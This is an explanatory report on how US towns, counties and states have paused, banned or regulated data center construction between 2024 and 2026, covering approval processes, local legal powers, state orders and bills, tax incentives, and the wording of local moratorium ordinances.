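# Local Pauses and Bans on Data Centers Where US States Have Not Acted

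## How a data center gets approved and who can refuse it

A data center is a building or campus of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. The United States has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to a Stanford University count cited in KXCV's *'They're already here'* (2026). Law professor Dave Owen recalled in MPR News' *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate* (2026) that around the start of 2025 many state and local governments were still eager to attract more. Over the next two years, hundreds of towns, cities and counties paused, restricted or banned them.

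The usual account of the shift to local action comes from three news reports of June 2026. In *Where legislatures lag, local officials are stopping data centers altogether*, Sewell and Quinn (2026) reported for the Columbia Missourian that state regulation had stalled in Missouri and many other states and that the fight had moved to city councils. TechRadar's *Americans are increasingly opposing data centers* lists dozens of local halts, state by state, but no statewide halt in force. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a research group's count of blocked and delayed projects.

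These amount to three claims: that states lag behind the building boom, that local officials are stopping data centers in the states' place, and that this resistance is a major obstacle to the industry's expansion. All three can be tested against laws, ordinances, election results and project records. But the second can be true only where local officials have the power to stop a data center, and that power varies a good deal from place to place.

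### What an AI data center is

A conventional data center draws around 10 to 25 megawatts (MW) of power, while one built for AI can draw 100 MW or more, according to the International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*. The industry calls the largest ones hyperscale data centers, and most of them serve a single big technology company. There is no agreed minimum size for hyperscale. The Missouri Department of Natural Resources starts at 10,000 square feet, which is smaller than an ordinary supermarket, and says such sites often need more than 30 MW and anywhere from 10 to more than 100 acres. Some proposals are far larger, such as one developer's plan to build on 2,100 acres in Hood County, a rural county southwest of Fort Worth, Texas (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

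Water use is harder to estimate because it depends on the cooling system. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute puts the top of the range at 5 million gallons a day, a figure KXCV repeats. For the 2,100-acre Texas project, the local water board's minutes show a request for 95 million gallons to fill the system once and then 150,000 gallons a day. The developer told The Texas Tribune that the board had the number wrong and that his three projects combined would need less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day.

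A data center's power demand is usually described to the public as a number of homes. A site that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year (100,000 kW × 8,760 hours). The average American household bought 863 kWh a month in 2024, or 10,356 kWh a year, according to federal figures in the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*. At that rate, the site uses as much electricity as about 84,600 homes. The IEA equates the same 100 MW with 100,000 households, which works out to an average demand of one kilowatt per home, a little less than Americans use. A site that averaged only 80 percent of its rated power would match about 68,000 homes, so any such figure is accurate to within a few tens of thousands at best.

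### One 300-megawatt project, from land option to tax break

Suppose a developer wants to put a 300 MW campus on farmland outside a small town. It would use as much power as roughly 254,000 homes. The Rockefeller Institute of Government describes a proposal of that size on 120 acres in Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York. No single office will approve or refuse the project. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a staff handout for lawmakers, makes the same point and adds that many of the reviews run at the same time, so the order below is only rough.

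The developer secures the land first, often by paying the owner for an option to buy it later at a set price. If the approvals fail, the developer drops the purchase and loses the payment. At this stage, only the owner can refuse.

Confidential talks follow with local officials, the electric utility and sometimes the state's economic development agency. In Louisiana, the utility's chief executive pitched Meta's data center to the head of that agency in a hotel lobby fifteen minutes after she was appointed, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that*. Officials may sign nondisclosure agreements, and projects go by code names. When Hood County's commissioners took up "Project Patriot" in July 2025, their agenda described it as a large capital investment with 60 permanent jobs, and nobody called it a data center. An official from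 the nearby city of Granbury told them that a nondisclosure agreement kept her from answering questions about the company. The commissioners still backed the project 3-1 in a nonbinding vote. A governing body can refuse such support, but refusing does not stop the project because no permit depends on it.

The most important decision is about land use. Local zoning law determines how a piece of land may be used, and farmland zoning rarely allows a server campus. When it doesn't, the developer needs either a rezoning or a special use permit (also called a conditional use permit or a special exception). A rezoning changes the permitted uses, and the town board, city council or county commission votes on it. A special use permit leaves the zoning unchanged and allows an individual project under stated conditions. Large campuses typically need one or the other, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) told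 its clients, and the public notice and hearings that come with them give opponents time to organize.

The local body can refuse either a rezoning or a permit, but refusing a rezoning is safer in court. A rezoning is a legislative choice, and American judges have deferred to such choices since 1926, when the Supreme Court upheld the zoning of Euclid, Ohio. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a working paper on the law of local pauses, explains that the decision stands if reasonable people could debate it. A permit decision is narrower because the ordinance lists the criteria, and a board that refuses an applicant who meets them has to explain why.

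If the zoning already allows data centers on a site, the developer can build by right, without a public hearing, vote, or other discretionary decision, as long as the plans meet the written rules. Fairfax County, Virginia, allows this in some industrial and commercial zones, up to certain sizes. Harrisonburg, Virginia, used to allow it in industrial zones but now requires a special use permit. Many older zoning codes do not mention data centers, so officials have to decide which existing category fits, according to the National League of Cities' *Community Strategies to Address Data Center Development and Operation* (2025). A town that opposes a proposed data center may therefore have given up its chance to refuse it years earlier, when it zoned the land for warehouses or light industry.

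A developer who expects trouble from the county can also seek to have a city annex the site, which puts the land under the city's rules. Google chose this route in Linn County, Iowa, where a county supervisor had spoken of securing water for such projects. According to Iowa Public Radio's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns against lawmakers* (2026), the company said it would build in Palo, a town of about 1,600 people, by having the town annex the county site.

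Once the zoning is settled, a planning board or its staff reviews the site plan, which covers the layout of buildings, drainage, landscaping, noise control and fire access. They can generally send it back only if it breaks an existing standard. In Utah, such administrative reviews generally need no public hearing. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart for Maryland, allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan and 6 to 9 for the site plan, with more time for engineering drawings and for grading and building permits. Done one after another, without an optional sketch stage, the local steps take 39 to 65 months. Overlapping them would shorten that, but a slow council can still delay a developer by a year without refusing anything.

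Water and sewer service come from a city department, a private company or a separate water district, whose board can refuse to serve a project. In Hood County, a local water utility's board turned down a request from an 862-acre project called Fort Spunky. The county commissioners, who had approved the project's concept plan, then revoked their approval on the ground that the project had no guaranteed water. The developer sued. A project that drills its own wells avoids the utility but may need state water rights. In Utah, the public has 20 days to protest an application for those rights. Missouri has no such control, since its law lets landowners make any reasonable use of water that borders or lies beneath their land.

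Our developer applies for electricity to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and the available power plants can carry another 300 MW. In Maryland, the regional grid operator, PJM, takes part in that study, and the developer has to make financial commitments to the power company. A state utility commission may then review the contract. In Utah, projects that expect to reach 100 MW within five years can choose among several routes, some with little or no commission involvement. Utilities usually delay projects rather than refuse them outright. AEP Ohio, a large utility, halted new data center connections until July 2025, according to *Bans and Moratoriums*, a policy guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. A long queue can also delay a project by itself. By May 2026, large projects had asked the main Texas grid operator for 439 gigawatts, five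 times the highest demand the grid has ever met. About 89 percent of those projects were data centers, and energy experts doubt that all of them will be built.

State environmental agencies get involved late in the approval process. Backup diesel generators often need an air permit, clearing an acre or more of land needs a stormwater permit, and discharging wastewater into a river needs another. In Utah, a requirement to monitor the air before construction can add about a year. An agency can refuse a permit or attach conditions, but only on pollution grounds. Missouri's environmental agency, for example, has no say over zoning, noise, light or the quantity of water a site uses, and it has no definition of a data center. It learns of a project when the application arrives, typically after the town or county knows.

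The last issue is money, although developers often raise it first. A tax abatement reduces or waives taxes to attract a project. As of May 2026, 38 states offered incentives specifically for data centers, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in the MPR News report, and local governments can add their own. New Albany, Ohio, agreed to waive all property tax on one data center for 15 years, and the developer promised stormwater work, scholarships and cultural programs in return. A council may refuse an abatement, but that only makes the project more expensive. The county judge of Hood County, Texas, who is the elected head of the county's governing board, argued that a tax deal might be the only leverage the county would ever have.

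Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told NPR that local governments are "really the only ones" who can turn a data center down. This slightly overstates their role, since a water board or a utility can stop one too. But local governments do have broader grounds for refusal. A council voting on a rezoning can decide that the project is wrong for the place, while a water board must base its decision on water and an air regulator on emissions. Bolthouse's remark fits Virginia much better than Texas.

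### Why a county in Kansas can pause what a county in Texas cannot

In January 2026, Harvey County, Kansas, adopted a moratorium on data centers that runs to the end of 2028, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*. A moratorium temporarily stops a local government from accepting or approving applications, usually so it has time to write new rules. A ban has no end date, though it may apply only to data centers above a certain size. A moratorium can lead to a ban, as in Groton, Connecticut, which halted data centers of more than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those above 12,500.

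A month after the Kansas vote, Hood County's commissioners twice voted down a moratorium. The proposal had local support, and residents lined the walls at the first meeting, which lasted eight hours. But the county judge and another commissioner warned that Texas counties had little authority to restrict development, and on the day of the first vote a state senator, Paul Bettencourt, asked the attorney general to investigate any county that tried. KERA's *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium, seeks attorney general's opinion* (2026) reported that after the second vote the commissioners asked the attorney general whether they had the power to impose a moratorium.

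Zoning and moratoriums both rest on the police power, a state's general authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. States delegate parts of this power to local governments, and Bommarito describes two opposite rules for how much they receive. Under Dillon's Rule, named after an Iowa judge of the 1860s, a local government has only the powers that the state has expressly granted, those that the grants necessarily imply, and those essential to its purposes. Any reasonable doubt about whether it has a power is resolved against it. About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule. Under home rule, a local government has general lawmaking power and can act unless the state has forbidden it.

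Many states grant home rule to some types of local government but not others. Michigan's cities have home rule, while its townships have only the powers the legislature gives them, so a city and a neighboring township facing the same developer may have different options. Ohio's constitution grants home rule to municipalities but not to counties or townships.

Texas cities can zone land, but counties typically cannot. In 2023 the attorney general's office advised one county that state law gave it no specific authority to ban solar farms, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023). A lawyer for residents there replied that such opinions are not binding. In May 2026 Hill County adopted a one-year moratorium, apparently the first by a Texas county. A developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres soon sued in federal court, arguing that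 the county had exceeded its lawful powers, and the county rescinded the measure, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Developers seem to have noticed that counties have less power to refuse them. Only 12 percent of existing Texas data centers are outside city limits, compared with nearly half of the planned ones.

A local government that can refuse a data center may still lack the power to pause approvals. Virginia counties have zoning and can vote down a rezoning, but in 1975 the state's supreme court threw out Fairfax County's emergency halt on new site plans because the zoning statutes gave it no express or implied power to impose one. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium, so it set about ending by-right development instead, so that each new project would need its own approval. Pennsylvania's highest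 court similarly reasoned in 2001 that the power to zone does not necessarily include the power to suspend zoning. By contrast, Bommarito counts 13 states whose statutes expressly authorize moratoriums. Minnesota's statute allows a city to halt a land use for up to one year.

A state can take back powers it has granted to local governments. Preemption occurs when state law overrides local law, or when federal law overrides state and local law, and home rule only partly protects local governments from it. A 2025 West Virginia law bars counties and cities from limiting large data center projects "in any way". In Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority decides on land use within its own project areas, where the ordinary city or county process does not apply.

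### Turning points, 2024 to 2026

- October 2024: Peculiar, Missouri, a suburb of Kansas City, turns away a proposed data center.
- August 2025: St. Charles, Missouri, adopts a one-year moratorium, among the first by any US city.
- April 2026: Voters in Festus, Missouri, remove four council members who supported a $6 billion data center.
- April 2026: Maine's governor vetoes a statewide moratorium on sites above 20 MW, as The Star's *A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) reports.
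- Summer 2026: New York's legislature passes a one-year moratorium, and Governor Kathy Hochul imposes a temporary one by executive order, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*.
- August 2026: Most states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause construction, writes Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*.
- October 2026: The count of local measures passed or proposed in California since June reaches at least 26, according to LAist's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (2026).
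- November 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections. Data centers had already become a voting issue for many people by the spring, according to Michigan Public.

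## What state legislatures and governors did

*As data center worries grow, here is every US state* (Collins, 2026), a list TechRadar published on June 9, 2026, included no statewide halt. Its summary line described state bills as "struggling to pass" while towns and councils were winning. That description was fair at the time, because Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide moratorium in April and New York's governor had not signed the one that the legislature passed five days before the list appeared.

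By early December 2026, no moratorium passed by a state legislature appears to have become law. The two statewide halts came from governors' orders. New York's governor paused state permits for large data centers in July, and the governor of Texas had paused grid connections by early August.

States have therefore lagged behind towns in stopping construction. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted its moratorium eleven months before New York's order. But states also set taxes, oversee electricity prices and issue environmental permits, and they acted on some of these earlier. Sewell and Quinn reported from Missouri that state regulation had stalled, although the legislature there had passed a law in 2025 raising rates for customers that use large amounts of energy, according to MPR News.

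### Hundreds of bills, 47 of them enacted

Tim Bernard tracks data center bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group. In the summer of 2025, he reviewed 308 bills from the previous few years for Tech Policy Press. About 98 of them, or 32 percent, would have created or increased incentives. A year later, in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) reviewed 473 bills from the 2026 legislative sessions, some of which had begun at the start of 2025. About 54 of these, or 11 percent, would create or increase incentives, and many of those would fund ways to limit the harm, such as capturing waste heat. Almost all the others, about 420 bills, try to address the problems data centers bring, or at least to study them.

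The drop from 32 to 11 percent exaggerates how much legislators have lost interest in incentives. The first set of bills covers several years and the second covers roughly one legislative cycle, so legislators may have introduced the 54 incentive bills in the second set at least as fast as the 98 in the first. The big change is in the number of other bills, which doubled from about 210 to about 420 in much less time. The two sets probably overlap a little, because Bernard counts almost 400 bills introduced in the past twelve months, which means 70 or more of the 473 already existed when he did his first review. He also sorted the bills for an advocacy group, and someone else might distinguish incentives from safeguards differently, but many bills would have to be reclassified to eliminate the shift.

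Nicholas Miller of the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) looks at states instead of bills and sees a milder change. He told MPR News that about as many states had considered creating an incentive as had considered pausing or cutting one, and that pauses and cuts became more common than new incentives as the sessions went on.

By the end of July 2026, 47 of the bills Bernard tracked had become law or passed as resolutions. That is about one in ten, and most bills fail whatever the subject. Sixteen of the 47 imposed new regulations on data centers, nine cut existing incentives, and twelve required data collection or a study. At least 34 states therefore passed no new regulations in that cycle. This is decent evidence that states lag, but it is incomplete because a count of bills leaves out governors' orders and utility commissions' decisions.

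### Maine's veto

Maine came close to being the first state with a moratorium. Its bill would have paused projects above 20 MW while officials studied the effects on the grid and communities, according to Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* (2026). The pause would have lasted until November 2027. In early April, Axios' *These states don't want data centers in their backyards* (2026) described Maine as on track to be the first state to ban construction outright.

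Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill later that month. Her stated reason was that it did not exempt one project with strong community support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). If that was her real reason, a bill with that exemption would probably be law now. Maine's legislature was ready to stop a project that the community wanted, which differs from the usual account of local officials acting because the state has not.

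### New York's order and the bill it did not replace

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, in the last hours of its session. The vote was 44-16 in the Senate and 102-39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would stop certain state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for one year. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On July 14 she issued Executive Order 62, which pauses permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. The order is separate from the bill, which could still become law while the order is in force.

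The order directs the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the state's environmental permits, to set aside applications to build or expand large data centers. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the pause applies only to discretionary permits, and only where the DEC had not yet found the application complete by the date of the order. It lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a statewide review of energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Quartz (2026) reported that the pause can last at most one year, so it should end by mid-July 2027.

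The order does not cover local permits. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that a project can go ahead if it needs zoning approval and building permits but no discretionary DEC permit. A 49 MW data center, which would use about as much electricity as 41,000 homes, can also go ahead. The 300 MW campus proposed in Lysander would have to wait only if it needs a discretionary DEC permit and its application was still incomplete on July 14. The order is therefore narrower than the name "statewide moratorium" suggests, though the largest projects will often need a DEC permit.

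The bill goes further than Hochul's order. It defines a data center as any facility with a peak demand of at least 1 MW, applies some renewable energy and labor requirements from 5 MW, and starts the moratorium at 20 MW. It would require a public hearing on each project and make certain large data centers fund programs in their host communities. It would also create a separate rate class, a category of customers with its own prices, so that data centers pay the electricity, drinking water and wastewater costs they cause. Assembly member Anna Kelles says in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that the bill's environmental review would also cover electronic waste, farmland and public health. She welcomed the order but still urged Hochul to sign the bill.

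The order is stricter than the bill in one respect, since only the bill exempts projects that have started construction by the time it takes effect. A developer who had broken ground but still needed a permit for an expansion could be better off under the bill.

Hochul's team said she used an order for speed, because the bill was complicated and would take time to work through, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, appeared beside Hochul at the signing. She told Axios, in *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026), that she was "really supportive" of the approach and expected negotiations over clearer guidelines for public hearings.

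The legislature passed more than 750 bills that session, and by September this one was among many awaiting Hochul's action, according to Hughes (2026) in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. It had still not reached her desk on December 2, when Gonzalez spoke at a rally. By then, lawmakers were saying that the governor's pause did not go far enough, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*.

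### The Texas pause on grid connections

Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit. The city council of Jefferson, in east Texas, followed on August 10 with a resolution opposing data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). In early September, Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) counted New York and Texas as the only states with "full state-wide blocks on data center permits".

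That description is too strong for New York, given the 50 MW threshold and the exemption for local permits. It is also imprecise for Texas, where the pause applies to grid connections, not permits to build. A developer who generates power on site may not need a grid connection, and one who does need it can still buy and prepare land during the pause.

But it makes sense for Texas to act on the grid. An audit could help separate serious requests from speculative ones in the state's long queue for connections. The state also has far more power over the grid than a Texas county has over land.

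### Virginia's proposed three-year moratorium

Virginia has more than 680 data centers operating or planned. State senators Russet Perry of Loudoun County and Danica Roem of Prince William County have filed Senate Bill 843, which would stop approvals for new data centers from July 2027 until July 2030, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026). It is one of several such bills that lawmakers will debate from January.

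Virginia's proposed moratorium bill reaches further into local government than the other measures described so far. It would bar localities from rezoning land for a data center, granting it a special use permit or approving its site plan, Scott (2026) reported in *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia*. Including site plans extends the halt to by-right projects, which don't need a rezoning or special use permit. The bill would also bar the state's environmental agency and utility regulator from approving data centers, and would bar anyone from advancing power lines or on-site generation that would serve only data centers. Its stated purpose is to give Virginia time to plan for the effects on the grid, transmission lines and ratepayers, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026).

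The bill would give Loudoun the blanket pause that the county believes it cannot lawfully adopt itself. It would also impose that pause on counties that want data centers and the tax revenue from them.

The chances of the proposed three-year halt in Virginia look uncertain at best. In September, Governor Abigail Spanberger targeted secrecy around data centers but did not back a moratorium (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy but stops short*, 2026). In June, leaders of the House of Delegates had offered the Senate a budget that dropped environmental standards for data centers and created a commission instead (WTOP News, *New House budget strips environmental standards for data centers in Va*, 2026). Since the House resisted those standards, it may not accept a three-year halt.

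### Laws about who pays for the electricity

Several states, including Missouri in a 2025 law, have acted on electricity prices without restricting data center construction. In July 2026, New Jersey governor Mikie Sherrill signed three such laws, according to an advocates' press release, readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026). One creates a separate process for setting data centers' electricity rates. Another ends the extra profit that utilities may earn for belonging to the regional grid. The third requires utilities to get new state approval for some transmission projects that customers pay for through their bills.

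These rules are easier to pass than a moratorium because legislators who want data centers can still vote for them. Even the White House, which favors fast construction, has endorsed the principle that data centers should cover their own power costs. But the rules don't help towns with noise, lost farmland or a falling water table, so residents' concerns may remain unaddressed even where the state has acted.

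The measures that passed focus less on water. New York's bill would put data centers in their own class for water charges, and Illinois governor JB Pritzker has asked legislators for water efficiency requirements, but neither proposal is law.

### Tax incentives in 38 states

NCSL's count of states with data center incentives rose from 37 in February 2026 to 38 in May. *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller, 2026) reports that all 37 offered at least an exemption from sales and use tax. The exemption matters because servers are expensive. Eleven of the 37 also exempted the electricity a data center uses, and five offered partial property tax abatements. To qualify, projects in 32 states had to reach a minimum investment, which ranged from $5 million to $500 million.

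Bernard's 11 percent is compatible with the 38 states in NCSL's count, because Bernard counted proposals from one legislative cycle, while NCSL counted tax exemptions that past legislatures enacted and that are still in force. Of those 38 states, 28 considered scaling back or ending their incentives in 2026, according to AlbanyCEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Bernard found nine enacted laws that made any cuts to incentives.

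Most cuts to data center tax incentives have been partial. According to E&E News' *Data centers used to be a prize. States are having second thoughts*, Washington State ended a sales tax exemption for replacement equipment in 2026, and Minnesota rolled back its exemption for electricity in 2025. Virginia passed legislation that changed its stance on incentives, according to LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States*. As of May 2026, Nebraska and South Dakota were the only states in the Midwest and Great Plains without a dedicated incentive. Hochul has said she will seek to repeal New York's sales tax exemptions for large data centers.

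Illinois governor JB Pritzker had praised the state's incentives when they passed in 2019, but in his 2026 State of the State speech he proposed a two-year pause on new tax credits. The legislature did not act, and in June he announced that he would impose the pause himself from July 1. Ohio governor Mike DeWine also paused his state's tax exemption while the legislature studies the industry. As announced, both pauses apply only to new awards and leave existing ones in place.

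Kentucky instead enacted sales tax exemptions in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Leddy in *Multistate Monitor*. State officials worry that if they cut their exemptions first, companies will choose a neighboring state. Andy Cvengros, who helps lead the data center practice at the real estate firm JLL, told Fortune (2025) that for the biggest companies "it's often a nonstarter if you don't have them". Cvengros works for the industry and has an interest in the exemptions, but legislators have clearly heard this argument.

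### The bills that stalled

By March 2026, lawmakers in at least 11 states, including Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia, had filed bills to halt data centers temporarily, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). By summer the usual figure was 15, but totals depend on what is counted. The construction trade group ASA, in *Data Centers* (2026), counted "significant restrictions" as well as moratoriums to reach 15, while Brookings cites NCSL for "more than half a dozen" states.

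A Vermont proposal would have banned all new data centers until summer 2030, while the Oklahoma and New Hampshire bills would have required state agencies to study the environmental and economic effects before any approval, according to Construction Reporter's *States Increasingly Contemplating Moves to Curb Continued Data Center Construction*. Neither Oklahoma nor South Dakota had a statewide pause by September. In Illinois, a broader regulatory bill, the POWER Act, also stalled, and Pritzker is still asking for special electricity rates for data centers and a framework for them to generate or pay for their own clean energy. Colorado's two competing data center bills in 2026 both failed, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado Lawmakers to Renew Data Center Fight in 2027 Session* (2026).

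The table sorts the main cases by what each state did. New York, Missouri and Illinois appear twice because each acted on one matter and stalled on another.

| Group | State | Measure and date | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paused construction or connections | New York | Governor's order on state permits at 50 MW and above, July 2026 | In force for up to a year | DLA Piper |
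| | Texas | Governor's order on grid connections, with an audit, by August 2026 | Still in force in September | Heatmap News |
| Set rules on electricity costs | New Jersey | Three laws, July 2026 | Governor signed all three | readMedia |
| | Missouri | Higher rates for very large users, 2025 | Law | MPR News |
| Cut or paused incentives | Illinois | Governor's pause on new tax credits, announced June 2026 | Took effect July 1 | MPR News |
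| | Ohio | Governor's pause on new exemptions, by June 2026 | Legislature studying the industry | MPR News |
| | Washington | End of exemption for replacement equipment, 2026 | Law | E&E News |
| | Minnesota | Rollback of electricity exemption, 2025 | Law | E&E News |
| No dedicated incentive | Nebraska | NCSL count, May 2026 | None on offer in May | MPR News |
| Restrictive bill not in law | Maine | Moratorium above 20 MW, April 2026 | Governor vetoed it | Brookings |
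| | New York | Moratorium from 20 MW, June 2026 | Passed, still unsigned | Dalban |
| | Missouri | Regulatory bills, 2026 | Stalled | Sewell and Quinn |
| | Illinois | POWER Act, 2026 | Stalled | |
| | Oklahoma, South Dakota | Moratorium bills, by March 2026 | Stalled | KBIA |
| | Colorado | Two competing bills, 2026 | Both died | The Denver Focal |
| Awaiting debate | Virginia | Three-year moratorium bill, October 2026 | Debate starts January 2027 | Williamsburg Yorktown Daily |

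### Running out of time, or choosing not to restrict

A state with no new law may have meant to restrict data centers and failed, or it may have wanted them. The claim that states lag doesn't distinguish between these cases, though only the first is a lag.

Legislative calendars limited what some states could do. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, a Republican, endorsed a statewide moratorium in August 2026, but the legislature meets in the first half of the year and could not pass one until 2027. She reportedly plans to put the proposal in her next budget. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the governor's order was the fastest route in 2026. New York's legislature passed its bill at the very end of the session, leaving no time for the negotiations that Hochul's staff say it still needs.

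In other states the governor wants the investment. Michigan's data center incentives took effect only in 2025, and two state representatives, Democrat Dylan Wegela and Republican James DeSana, already have legislation to repeal them. Governor Gretchen Whitmer still supports data centers, as long as the state protects ratepayers and water. Wegela does not expect his repeal to pass, but he told MPR News he hopes it will persuade local communities to adopt moratoriums and strong rules of their own.

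States that have already promised incentives also find it harder to restrict data centers. A legislature that offered a tax exemption last year to attract data centers would look unreliable if it banned them this year, and companies with approved projects would object loudly. This may be why Illinois and Ohio paused new incentives and left existing ones alone, although neither governor gave that reason.

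Lobbying surely plays a part, but showing that it killed any particular bill is hard. After Hochul's order, AI advocates feared that Democrats across the country would feel emboldened to add restrictions (Long and Webb, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*, 2026). Three weeks later, Aton found governors and state lawmakers hesitant to follow Hochul. Some of the pressure comes from labor. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs" (WAMC, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026), and a Democratic legislator may find that harder to ignore than a complaint from a technology company.

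People who want restrictions also disagree about which ones. New York's governor and legislature both wanted a one-year pause but differed on thresholds, exemptions and who should pay for what. Supporters of a study bill may think a ban until 2030 is reckless, while those who want the ban may see a study as a way of doing nothing. Jonathan Coppess, an agricultural policy expert at the University of Illinois, told MPR News that even a state is too small to deal with some of the effects because water and electricity cross state lines. He would like the federal government to help.

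The states that most clearly made a choice passed laws favoring the industry. Kentucky added exemptions two years in a row, and West Virginia barred local limits on large projects. Maine is harder to classify because the legislature voted to restrict data centers but the governor rejected the restrictions over a single project. South Dakota adopted no moratorium and offers no special tax break, which looks more like leaving the matter alone than courting the industry.

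Some legislators prefer to let towns and counties decide. Bernard found bills that would authorize or require local governments to regulate data centers through zoning, and others that would give them model ordinances or guidance on running a pause. Passing such a law is a state decision, even though the visible result is another county moratorium.

Several states will have another chance to act in their 2027 sessions. In Colorado, legislators are drafting a moratorium on hyperscale data centers alongside possible tax incentives for them, and Governor-elect Phil Weiser has promised to sign regulation. At least 18 Colorado municipalities have already imposed pauses.

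## What local pauses, bans and zoning limits say

The wording of a local moratorium determines which data center projects stop and for how long. In Arkansas, the City of Little Rock's draft *Temporary Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium & Public Review Ordinance* would pause projects above 250,000 square feet or 75 MW for 18 months. The moratorium in Mattoon, Illinois, has a much lower threshold of 21,780 square feet, about half an acre, and extends up to 1.5 miles beyond the city boundary, according to the City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

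A complete moratorium has seven parts: findings that give the reasons for it, a definition of a data center, a list of what officials will stop doing, exemptions, a length, work to finish during the pause, and terms for an extension. Many moratoriums omit some of these. Bommarito analyzed 348 texts, about 83 percent of them covering data centers, and found that 59 percent never define the use they pause and 77 percent contain no exemptions. These figures probably overstate the gaps in local drafting, because some of the texts are meeting minutes or motions, which tend to leave out detail. When he enlarged his sample from 98 texts to 348, adding more minutes and motions, the share with no findings rose from 14 to 25 percent.

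Savannah, Georgia, drafted one of the more detailed ordinances. It appears on the city council's agenda for August 27, 2026, as the City of Savannah's *Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026).

### Savannah's findings and definitions

The draft opens with the city's findings that data centers use large amounts of water and power and produce waste heat, diesel exhaust, construction traffic and constant noise from cooling equipment. The city also finds that its zoning code has no setbacks, noise limits or water limits written for data centers.

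Some of these claims are overstated. The City of Savannah says large data centers often need millions of gallons of water a day, which may be true of the biggest campuses. But its pause covers data centers as small as 10 MW, the low end of the range for a conventional data center. The city also cites infrastructure capacity assessments as evidence for the pause, but the draft orders a study whose first task is to find out how much capacity the city has.

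The findings describe a gap in Savannah's own zoning code and don't mention a failure by the state to act. Little Rock's draft gives the same reason, and Bommarito found that about a third of the texts he studied cite a local gap of this kind. This complicates the claim that local officials are acting in the states' place. A Georgia law on data centers' electricity rates, for example, would still leave Savannah without a noise limit for them.

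Boise, Idaho, fits the claim better. On November 6, 2026, Mayor Lauren McLean proposed a pause on what she called mega data centers. "In the absence of a statewide moratorium, I'm pulling the emergency brake," she said (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). The council approved the pause four days later, and it took effect immediately.

Savannah's definitions are long because the drafters expected developers to look for ways around them. A "large-scale data center" has at least 10 MW of designed electrical capacity, enough for about 8,500 homes. A developer might try to split a 12 MW project into two 6 MW buildings, so the draft adds together data centers that are within 1,000 feet of each other, share infrastructure such as a substation, or have a common owner. Read literally, two 6 MW data centers on opposite sides of the city would count as one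 large one if the same company owned them, and so would two on neighboring lots with unrelated owners. A later clause has the city manager weigh these factors together, so the city may not apply the rule this literally.

The draft is stricter about conversions than new construction. It would ban converting an industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center of any size. A developer could build a new 9 MW data center during the pause but could not put a 2 MW one in an empty warehouse of that size. The city wants to keep those buildings for other industrial employers.

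Other places measure size in other ways:

- Madison, Wisconsin, starts at 10,000 square feet and counts only data centers that are the main use of a property, which leaves out one serving a research lab or an office building (In Business Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison*).
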